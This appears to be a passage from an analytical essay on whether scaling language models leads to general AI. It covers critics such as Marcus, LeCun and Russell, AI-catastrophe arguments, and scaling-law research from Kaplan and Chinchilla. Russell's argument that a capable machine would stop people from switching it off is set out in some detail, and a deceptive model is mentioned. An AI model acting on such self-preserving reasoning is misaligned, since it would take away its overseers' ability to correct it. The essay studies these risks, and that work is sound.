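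1. **A model of the current situation.** A household robot has to keep track of what is in the house, and a system reading a story has to keep track of the characters and their history.
2. **Knowledge it can reuse.** From the fact that most people in Warsaw speak Polish, it should infer that Lech from Warsaw probably does, and that a visitor might want to learn some.
3. **Relations between things.** Recognising a person and a glass of juice in a video is not enough. The system should work out that the person drank the juice and is no longer thirsty.
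4. **Compositionality.** It should understand a phrase from its parts. A woman who "went up a mountain and came down with a diamond" presumably now has a diamond.
5. **Common sense**, starting from time, space and causality.
6. **Reasoning about what it knows.** If two juices are harmless, drinking a mixture of them is unlikely to kill anyone, although GPT-3 had continued one of their test prompts with a death.
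7. **Human values.** When a group tested GPT-3 as a medical adviser, it told a simulated patient to kill himself.

They also had five complaints about Stanford's report. They thought the name "foundation model" was misleading. They found too much "magical thinking", such as the statement that foundation models can help a surgical robot, with no explanation of how. They said the Stanford researchers had ignored what linguists, psychologists and earlier AI researchers knew, and had not admitted that the models' practical effect was still modest outside a few uses such as translation and web search. Finally, they thought the backing of such a powerful university would encourage the whole field to neglect alternatives.

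The complaint about reliability was fair as a description of GPT-3, and Tamkin and his co-authors had similarly noted that small changes in a prompt could greatly affect the result. But they concluded that, because performance depends so much on wording, a failure on one prompt is poor evidence that a task is beyond the model.

The list of seven elements is better as a specification than as an argument against scaling, because a network might learn to do what the list requires without anyone building it in. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to keep track of a board it had never seen, which is a tiny instance of the first element. Marcus and Davis saw no good reason to expect this to happen on a useful scale, and they pointed out that the famous successes of AI had relied on specialised designs. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined many techniques, and AlphaGo and the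 poker program Libratus used elaborate search methods. Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" addresses whether such structure keeps its value as computers get faster.

Even so, they did not want people to abandon the models. They called the results "intriguing" and worth pursuing, and expected large pre-trained models to be commercially important for some time. But they thought it unwise to assume that these techniques would be enough for AI in general.

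### The quarrel over the name

Some critics objected more to the assumptions behind the name than to the models' shortcomings. Mark Riedl, of Georgia Tech, called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presented the models as an inevitable part of any future AI. Emily Bender said that exaggerated claims about the models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. She also asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*.

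Her question had some merit. Stanford HAI's invitation to the event, *Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021), lists ten discussion topics. They include unequal effects, accountability for harm and the concentration of power, but not whether there are cases in which nobody should build or use such a model.

Meredith Whittaker, of the AI Now Institute, called the new name "an attempt at erasure", arguing that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the history of criticism of large language models, including Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Her point about searches was plausible in August 2021, when the term was new. Her claim that the name was meant to hide this history is much weaker, since the Stanford researchers cite the parrots paper on the first page of their introduction.

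### Stanford's reply

In October 2021 the centre published several of the critiques, along with its own answer, *Reflections on Foundation Models*, by Bommasani and Liang. They said their colleagues had debated names for weeks and then held a tournament, whose losers included "base model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". They considered "language model" too narrow because the category also covered models of images, proteins and molecules. They insisted that foundation models were "neither 'foundational' nor the foundations of AI". They thought existing ones were shaky foundations, and they wanted the name to make people inspect them.

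They quoted Malik's list of what AI needs and agreed with it, but replied that foundation models can be grounded and increasingly should be. CLIP learned from pictures with text, and MERLOT learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural network that models how physical objects change.

These examples address Bender and Koller's argument better than Malik's. They show that a foundation model need not be limited to text, and Bender and Koller had already said that their argument did not cover such models. Malik had asked for interaction as well as perception, and CLIP and MERLOT only process images and text. Grounding also does not guarantee the reliability that Marcus and Davis wanted. They had mentioned an error by CLIP, which classified an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on it.

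Bommasani and Liang denied that attention to foundation models had to displace other research. Members of the centre also worked on other methods, and many were sceptical about aspects of the models. They suggested that a foundation model could quickly propose an answer, which a slower method with explicit rules or causes could then check and improve. That hope doesn't show that the field would divide its effort this way. Their own report partly supported Bender, since it found that NLP had converged on a few models within about two years.

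After the reply, the two sides agreed more than their language suggested. Neither believed that scaling text prediction was enough for general intelligence, and both thought other methods would matter. Stanford's enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that academic AI had accepted the scaling hypothesis. The two sides still disagreed about how much research to organise around one family of models when nobody knew its limits.

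### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared a Turing Award for his part in creating deep learning, so his doubts were about language models, not neural networks. In June 2022 he published a long proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It starts from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a machine needs. LeCun attributed this to the teenager's existing world model, an internal sense of how things move and what is likely to happen next, which people acquire mostly by observation in infancy.

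His proposed system has six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory stores it. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. The system then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. A configurator adjusts the other parts to the task.

The world model is the hardest part. A language model can assign a probability to each of some 50,000 tokens, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video. Much of a frame is also both unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun therefore proposed to predict a summary of what comes next instead of every detail. If x is what the system has seen and y is what follows, an encoder turns them into summaries s(x) and s(y), and training reduces the error

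error = distance between s(y) and prediction(s(x), z)

where z stands for whatever x does not determine, such as which way a car will turn at a junction. Because the encoder can leave the leaves out of s(y), the system need not spend effort on predicting them. (Training also has to stop the encoder from leaving out everything, since empty summaries are very easy to predict.)

LeCun thought that larger language models would not make this design unnecessary. They handle tokens well but not the continuous signals of the physical world, and they reason poorly because they do not search among possible interpretations or plans. In talks from 2023 he added an argument about errors. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

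P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from one. If the model can notice an error and go back, a longer answer may be more accurate than a short one, since it leaves room for checking. This was LeCun's weakest argument. His points about video and planning describe real difficulties, although a developer can deal with planning by adding search to a language model instead of replacing it. LeCun continued with his own approach, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company to pursue it.

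His doubts about language models are also no reason to expect AI to stay weak. The machine he wants to build would plan its actions to achieve an objective, and alignment researchers worried about that sort of system before they turned to language models.

### How common the doubts are

The 2025 AAAI report includes a survey of 475 people in the association's community. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% gave a company. Just over half (53%) were in North America, and around a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

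This result is easy to overstate. The question covered all current approaches, though Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a verdict on scaling up large language models. Participants also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Participants were volunteers, and researchers with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to respond. The survey took place before the spring of 2025, so they answered without having seen the systems of the past year and a half.

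Even with those reservations, 76% is strong evidence of widespread doubt. Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and facts. This is close to what Marcus and Davis had recommended. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 75% considered embodiment important for the future of AI research, as Malik did, though people who choose that topic are likely to think so.

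The doubters still thought safety mattered. Two thirds of respondents found ethics and safety relevant to their own research, and Teun van der Weij, who posted the results on LessWrong, noted that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place. In the report's chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell give one reason for academics' caution. AI had gone through several "winters" after researchers had promised too much, and they learned to avoid speculating about the future. If Conitzer and Russell are right, some of the doubt is a professional habit that has little to do with any particular method or with what the latest model could do.

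### Adding search, tools and reinforcement learning

Marcus and Davis gave the example of converting 1,256 Indian rupees to Danish kroner, an everyday question that foundation models could not handle. An assistant such as Siri looks up the exchange rate and multiplies, but a model like GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. The AAAI panel reports that developers have since dealt with such problems by connecting models to calculators, databases and search systems that fetch relevant documents. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step.

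Sceptics can claim this as support, as Marcus did in a July 2025 essay on OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which both did better on some problems when they could run code. He argued that a neural network that calls on a program with explicit rules is a hybrid, which he had recommended for years while others trusted in scaling. He has a point against anyone who believed that predicting text would be enough on its own, though the GPT-3 researchers and Branwen had both allowed for other kinds of training.

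The additions also match the sceptics' recommendations only in part. A calculator or a database is symbolic, and a model that uses one is a hybrid in Marcus's sense. Reinforcement learning is a general, non-symbolic method that adjusts the same network, and when it improves a model's reasoning without outside tools, the result counts in favour of learning over built-in rules. None of the additions is the hand-designed model of time, space and causality that Marcus and Davis thought common sense must start from, or the world model that LeCun proposed. Researchers have to remove the additions one at a time and measure what the system can still do to find out how much each one contributes.

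For anyone judging danger, a system's abilities matter more than which of its components produced them. A hybrid that can break into a computer is as dangerous as a pure language model that can do the same. The sceptics' arguments were about what one method could achieve by itself. In 2021, for example, Marcus and Davis were careful to write that foundation models could not match AlphaGo or Libratus "on their own". Companies were free to add other methods to supply what the models lacked.

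## Fear of AI catastrophe without belief in scaling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shares many of Gary Marcus's and Yann LeCun's doubts about language models, but he also thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. He can hold both views because the main argument for expecting a catastrophe is older than large language models and does not depend on them.

### An argument without language models

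Russell presents the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in a magazine article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. It has three premises:

1. By one method or another, somebody will build AI that is far more capable than people.
2. People cannot specify what they want completely and correctly, and a highly capable machine that pursues the wrong objective will do enormous harm.
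3. Learning to control such machines may take a long time.

If all this is true, work on control should begin before anyone knows which method will succeed. Russell wrote that "we cannot predict exactly how the technology will develop or on what timeline", but that people must still plan for it.

He expects such AI by some route for both physical and economic reasons. He asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform a human brain. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he also estimates what general AI might be worth. Giving everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in a rich country would mean raising world output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. With that much to gain, companies and governments that fail with one method will presumably try another. This is a good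 reason to expect general AI eventually, but not by any particular date.

The difficulty with objectives comes from what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. Suppose people's welfare is x × y. They ask a machine to maximise x, forget to mention y, and give it 10 units of resources to divide between the two.

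machine's choice: x = 10, y = 0, welfare = 0

best choice: x = 5, y = 5, welfare = 25

A more capable machine that finds 1,000 units still leaves people with nothing, when they could have had 250,000. The result is the same whether the machine learned to plan from text, from video games or by a method nobody has invented yet.

Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine would foresee that people might switch it off when they saw y falling, and would prevent this because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. It would not need a survival instinct to do so. This is his answer to LeCun, who said that machines will not have destructive "emotions" unless people build them in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell thinks the program may well understand this, but that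 nothing in its objective would make it care.

Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. What matters is

latest safe start = date of arrival − time needed to prepare

If powerful AI arrives in 2069 and preparation takes 40 years, people can wait until 2029 to start, but if scaling brings the arrival forward to 2035, they should have started in 1995. (All these figures except 2069 are invented.) Language models matter to the argument because they may change when powerful AI arrives. They also give researchers a system to study, which became part of the case for "prosaic" alignment.

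### How far the method matters

Russell's premise about objectives fits a machine that receives a goal and plans how to achieve it. Nobody gives a pure language model such a goal, although it may pick up goals from its training text, as Stanford's chapter on AI safety suggested. That text also contains much about what people want, but a model can represent this without pursuing it. So anyone applying Russell's argument to a particular method still has to show that the method produces systems with goals people did not choose.

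It's also hard to prepare for a machine when nobody knows how it will work. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum compared funding such research to setting fire to the money, and thought that safety work on language models would help only if language models led to AGI. Another contributor agreed that a completely new method might make many existing safety techniques useless, but thought this made the situation worse. Both can be right, because an unknown method is more dangerous when people are less ready for it, and any particular preparation is also less likely to help.

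Russell's own proposal is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. The proposal is meant to apply to many methods, but somebody would still have to build it into whichever one succeeds.

### Russell on language models

In February 2020, a few months before GPT-3, Russell told the Carnegie Council (2020) that this would be "the decade where we figure out language". He said people could not have a real conversation with the assistants on their phones, because machines did not understand language.

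Two years later he found GPT-3's abilities "intriguing" but called it "overly optimistic" to suggest that more data or computing power would be enough for general AI. Language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, but their understanding was still "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought the field needed breakthroughs in understanding language, making decisions over long periods and using accumulated knowledge to learn more. He also expected researchers to return over the following decade to systems with separate parts based on logic and probability.

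Someone who thinks breakthroughs are necessary doesn't have to expect AI to arrive late. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell pointed out that breakthroughs can happen overnight. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared it impossible to extract energy from atoms, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a sudden breakthrough is possible, though not that one is likely. Russell has also quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins" and that success might take five to 500 years. Russell thought in 2022 that this was still true.

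"I have never bought into the scaling argument," he said before a summit in Delhi in early 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*. He called the flexibility of language models unprecedented in the history of AI, but thought AGI was still several major breakthroughs away. He also said that if anyone reaches AGI first, "everyone loses", because nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people.

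In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian science site ERR Novaator, he compared the fashion for language models to the boom in expert systems in the 1980s. He finds it odd that researchers train what are in effect circuits. Before general-purpose computers, people wired up a circuit for each kind of calculation, and they stopped as soon as they could write programs. He admits there is a good reason to train circuits rather than programs. A small change usually breaks a program, so a learning method can't improve it little by little.

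Russell still considers current models dangerous. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as calling the training of language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". In the Estonian interview, he warned that models anyone can download might within a year become so capable that releasing them would be like handing out weapons to billions of people. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he said "I think it's about time" of OpenAI's decision to scrap a planned model because tests had shown it to be deceptive. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman asked him what a disaster on that scale might look like, and he suggested an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks.

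These warnings are consistent with his doubts, since a system could help someone engineer a pathogen even if it fell well short of general capability. But Russell also relies on people who may expect more from scaling than he does. In Delhi he cited engineers at leading laboratories who had told him that the chance of human extinction from their work was 60% or 70%. He compared this with a limit of one in 10 million per year for a serious failure at a nuclear plant, and said that the industry was off "by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His arithmetic was loose, because even a 100% chance of extinction would be only 10 million times that limit. If the engineers are so worried because they expect scaling to work, Russell, who doubts that it will, ought to discount their estimates.

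### Yudkowsky and MIRI before and after GPT-3

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI, the institute he co-founded, originally imagined that advanced AI would come from someone finding the right design, with scaling playing almost no role. In their typical scenario, a small team writes a program that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to far more capable than people within days, weeks or perhaps months. The program needs very little computing power, and people who discuss the scenario call it a "brain in a box in a basement".

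GPT-3 supported one part of Yudkowsky's outlook and counted against another. In 2020 Yudkowsky claimed GPT-3 as a victory over the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to advance through many specialised tools. GPT-3 was a fairly unstructured network, and it could write a small working app from a short description although nobody had trained it for that. But it came from making an existing design much larger, which is not how AI advances in the basement scenario. In a conversation from late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 favoured Paul Christiano's expectations over Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning Dario Amodei's, which he thought was close to Christiano's.

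Yudkowsky did not fully accept the case for scaling. Christiano told him that he saw no "core of generality" missing from GPT-3, and expected such systems to improve smoothly until they reached human level. Yudkowsky suspected that they had very different ideas of how intelligence works, a disagreement that loss alone could not settle. He asked which abilities Christiano expected within five years from simply adding more layers.

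MIRI nevertheless moved some of its attention to the kind of network behind GPT-3, according to the forum post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*. Its writer also recalls Yudkowsky saying privately that a future GPT plus "a few other things" could threaten humanity's existence. If the recollection is right, he had come to see language models as a possible part of a dangerous system, which is a much weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis.

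In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI with anything like current techniques, and its argument does not depend on larger language models being enough to produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares use current models mainly to show that companies grow these systems without understanding them, and so can't choose the systems' goals. This makes the problem of objectives harder than it is in Russell's standard model, because even if people could write down exactly what they wanted, they would not know how to make a network pursue it.

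### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, studies the algorithms of the human brain, the only system that everyone agrees has general intelligence. He expects powerful AI to come from learning methods like the brain's, which researchers have yet to work out. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he wrote that his view is much closer to the old basement scenario than most safety researchers' views are. He added that many of them think language models have "already falsified" that scenario.

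He has also said that he does not believe anyone can turn a language model into a system that keeps learning. People learn from experience for decades, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use what is in its prompt, but he doesn't think this is an adequate substitute.

If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI needs little computation, governments can't prevent it by watching the largest data centres. And if it works differently from language models, their steady progress gives little warning of when it will arrive. But the forecast is hard to test because the method doesn't exist yet. The human brain shows that such a method is possible, but not that a small team will find it soon.

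One critic pointed out to Byrnes that AI progress had stalled for decades before, and that there was no guarantee it wouldn't stall again. Byrnes agreed, but called a guarantee "the wrong threshold". Christiano had likewise argued that a modest chance is enough to act on, which also applies to someone who is very unsure about language models.

Byrnes still needs a reason to think that such an AI would be ruthless. He lists three that other people might give, which he calls the arguments from external competition, internal competition and training. He describes all three as "directionally valid", which is a fairly modest claim. Someone could accept everything he says about the brain and still hope that developers will find a way to make brain-like AI care about people.

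### Catastrophe from unreliable systems

A system can also cause a catastrophe because it doesn't work well enough. Suppose an early-warning system checks for incoming missiles once an hour and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. It makes 8,760 checks a year, so it will raise a false alarm nearly once a year on average. An officer who examines each alarm can discard the false ones, but if the system can launch missiles by itself, the first false alarm may start a war. The danger comes from the authority people give the system, and it exists even if the system has no goals of its own and isn't very intelligent.

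People who think language models will remain unreliable have more reason to worry about this than people who expect them to improve. The remedies also differ, because an army can keep a person in charge of the decision or refuse to use the system, and neither requires solving the problem of objectives. Russell worries about smaller versions of the same danger, and told ERR Novaator that software matters in a different way once courts use it to decide who goes to prison.

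Unreliable systems tend to give some warning, because a program that makes mistakes at random will usually make many small ones before a disastrous one. Russell argued in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that a highly capable AI, by contrast, would have no incentive to cause a catastrophe from which people could recover, because governments would then shut it down. But if an unreliable system controls weapons, its first serious mistake may be disastrous.

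Some of the NLP researchers in the 2022 survey had weapons launches of this sort in mind, and 36% of all respondents found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. Only 17% agreed with a strong claim about what scaling could do for their field. Even if all of them also found such a catastrophe plausible, about 19% of respondents must have found it plausible without accepting the claim.

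### Four combinations of belief

| | Fears an AI catastrophe | Does not fear one |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects existing methods, scaled up, to be enough or nearly enough for general capability** | Gwern Branwen; Paul Christiano | Jensen Huang |
| **Doubts this** | Stuart Russell; Steven Byrnes; MIRI before GPT-3 | Yann LeCun; Emily Bender and Alex Hanna |

Christiano's place in the table is based on his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky and his later statements. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that Christiano warned on a podcast in November 2026 about how fast AI might advance.

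Huang is harder to place. As chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, he said in 2024 that AI might pass any human test within about five years. In early 2025 he said at a trade show that models were still becoming more capable with more data and computation. He had an obvious commercial reason to say so. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that Huang regards safety and alignment as engineering problems and therefore expects the laboratories to solve them. By this account, Huang would become very strict if they couldn't, because a chip company is used to products that have to work every time.

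Belief in scaling is neither necessary nor sufficient for fearing an AI catastrophe, since Russell fears one without believing in scaling and Huang believes in scaling but doesn't fear one much. Huang and Christiano disagree more about how hard AI will be to control than about how capable it will become. LeCun and Russell, who both doubt that language models are enough, also disagree about control.

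Scaling can still make the fear more urgent. In July 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later did safety work at Anthropic, wrote that prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get", and that the deadline might be very early. Even Russell's language about dates has changed. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, reports that at a meeting some time before 2020 he loosely guessed that superintelligence would arrive within his children's lifetime. When NDTV asked him in September 2026 whether AI could threaten humanity's existence within years, he said that it definitely could if people made mistakes in developing and governing it. These were different questions, so the answers don't show exactly how far he has moved, but he had never accepted the scaling hypothesis when he gave the second one.

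## What scaling laws showed about future abilities

How soon people need to be ready for powerful AI depends partly on whether scaling will produce it. Those who expected this often cited scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. The formulas predicted loss well, although researchers had to correct an important part of them within about two years. They did not predict what a model with a given loss would be able to do, so anyone forecasting abilities had to estimate that separately.

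### Loss as a power of computation

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three formulas, each of which applies when only one resource is scarce:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

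L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the average loss per token. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary and token positions. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the amount of computation, assuming the developer uses it in the best way. It is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a day. The large constants depend on how a program splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls as N, D or C grows.

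Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2²⁰).

| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Loss by the formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage, so each lowers it by less than the one before. The first increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.29 and the last by 0.20.

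The regularity was still striking because it held over eight orders of magnitude of computation and hardly depended on the shape of the network. A wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a GPT-2 design with 48. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the behaviour of molecules, but nobody had a comparable derivation for language models. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

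Kaplan and colleagues expected the line to flatten at some point, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss can't reach zero. They also noticed that two of their formulas eventually contradict each other, because the computation formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for the amount of text used. The two cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The researchers guessed that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3, published four months later, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train by their estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is roughly a third of the computation at the crossing point.

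### The Chinchilla correction

Developers could also use the 2020 formulas to decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. With ten times the computation, they should make the model more than five times larger but use slightly less than twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data", Kaplan and colleagues wrote. Developers followed the advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

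Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, a model should be about three times larger and train on about three times as much data. They estimated this relationship in three ways: training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, varying the size within a fixed computation budget to find the lowest loss, and fitting a single formula to all the results. The best model size grew as computation to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, where Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73.

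Part of the difference came from the training schedule. Training adjusts a model's parameters by smaller and smaller amounts on a schedule, and the model does best if the schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to. Many of their models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

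The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which used about the same computation as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the data.

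| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size, by the formula | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data, by the formula | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss, by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on 62 tasks from BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

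Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Chinchilla beat it on 51 of the 57 exam subjects and did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was smaller.

The evidence at this scale was thin, since Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large models to compare. Their third method also had a suspiciously narrow error range, from 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of their data and disputed those ranges. The practical advice does not depend on that method alone, since the other two gave nearly the same answer. The rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's own ratio.

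The correction supports the narrow claim about scaling, because loss still fell predictably once developers divided compute better between model size and data. But a trend fitted to one way of training may not hold for another. Data also became a more serious limit, since a model with a trillion parameters now seemed to need about 21 trillion tokens, some 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

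### From loss to ability

The scaling-law formulas only predict a model's loss from the computation used to train it. To forecast general ability, someone must also predict task scores from the loss and then judge general ability from those scores.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on language tasks that matter, and warned that abilities might change suddenly even while loss fell smoothly. They pointed out that an economy's total output can grow steadily without showing which inventions are behind the growth. They thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra for discussions and comments, so at least some alignment researchers had probably read the warning early.

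A model can gain an important ability with little visible change in its loss curve because, as Branwen had noted, rare mistakes barely affect the average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum. A model learns to add, and the probability it gives to those answers rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on each answer falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. If the average was about 2, that is a drop of roughly 0.2%, too small to notice on the graph. The loss curve is therefore compatible with gradual, sudden or hardly any progress on a particular skill.

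### The premise nostalgebraist rejected

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument in four premises:

1. Developers can keep lowering loss with more computation and data, without new ideas.
2. Loss might fall all the way to the level that remains because text is unpredictable.
3. A model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
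4. Models become more intelligent fast enough, as loss falls, for all this to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three premises and rejected the fourth. Scaling matters a great deal if a model needs ten times the computation to become noticeably more intelligent, but if it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times, scaling won't produce that improvement in practice, even if the other premises are all true. He noted that Gwern Branwen, in his essay on GPT-3, had seen the same gap in the argument and filled it by arguing that GPT-3 was already much more capable than GPT-2. So nostalgebraist asked whether GPT-3 really was much more capable.

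His first reason for doubt was that people tested GPT-3 with prompts. A mouse in a maze has food as a reason to show what it can do, but a language model is trained only to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes. A prompt therefore tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can work out which task the user means. Larger models get better at both, so an observer may mistake a better guess about the task for greater skill at it.

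Experiments by another blogger, janus, support this. When GPT-3 was given no examples and failed to translate a French sentence, it had often printed a blank line or another French sentence rather than an attempted translation. Examples helped mainly by making the request clear. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus added a result on sorting lists of five whole numbers. GPT-3 got 28% right from a description in ordinary language, 50% after ten examples, and 76% from a prompt that looked like documentation for the programming language Python. The model and its loss were the same in all three cases. A task score therefore depends on how the model is tested as well as on its loss, which makes it hard to calculate one from the other.

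Nostalgebraist thought that prompts greatly underestimate what a model can do. He compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that engineers had fine-tuned for each task, and found that they did about equally well on most of the tasks. He wrote that either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or its extra size had been a dramatic failure. The comparison doesn't show which is true, or that scaling adds little, because BERT-Large's parameters had been adjusted to the tasks and GPT-3's had not. He later added that researchers had found a fairer way to test GPT-type models, but he knew of no such result for one as large as GPT-3.

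He also had a mathematical reason to expect gradual progress. Raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69, but raising it from 50% to 51% lowers the loss by only 0.02. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is worst. He inferred that even a small model becomes tolerable at nearly everything, and that a larger one mostly makes the same mistakes less often. OpenAI researchers had suggested that models with 100 million parameters identify every American president as George Washington. But when nostalgebraist gave small models a list of presidents with their dates, the right name was often among their top ten guesses.

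This argument is about probabilities, and in 2021 nostalgebraist knew of only one ability, arithmetic, that seemed to arrive suddenly. By November he had added a correction, because early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, included two on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

The better reply came from janus, who used the arithmetic that Yann LeCun would later use against language models. Many tasks consist of a long series of steps, and if one bad token ruins an answer of 100 tokens,

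| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance that the whole answer is |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

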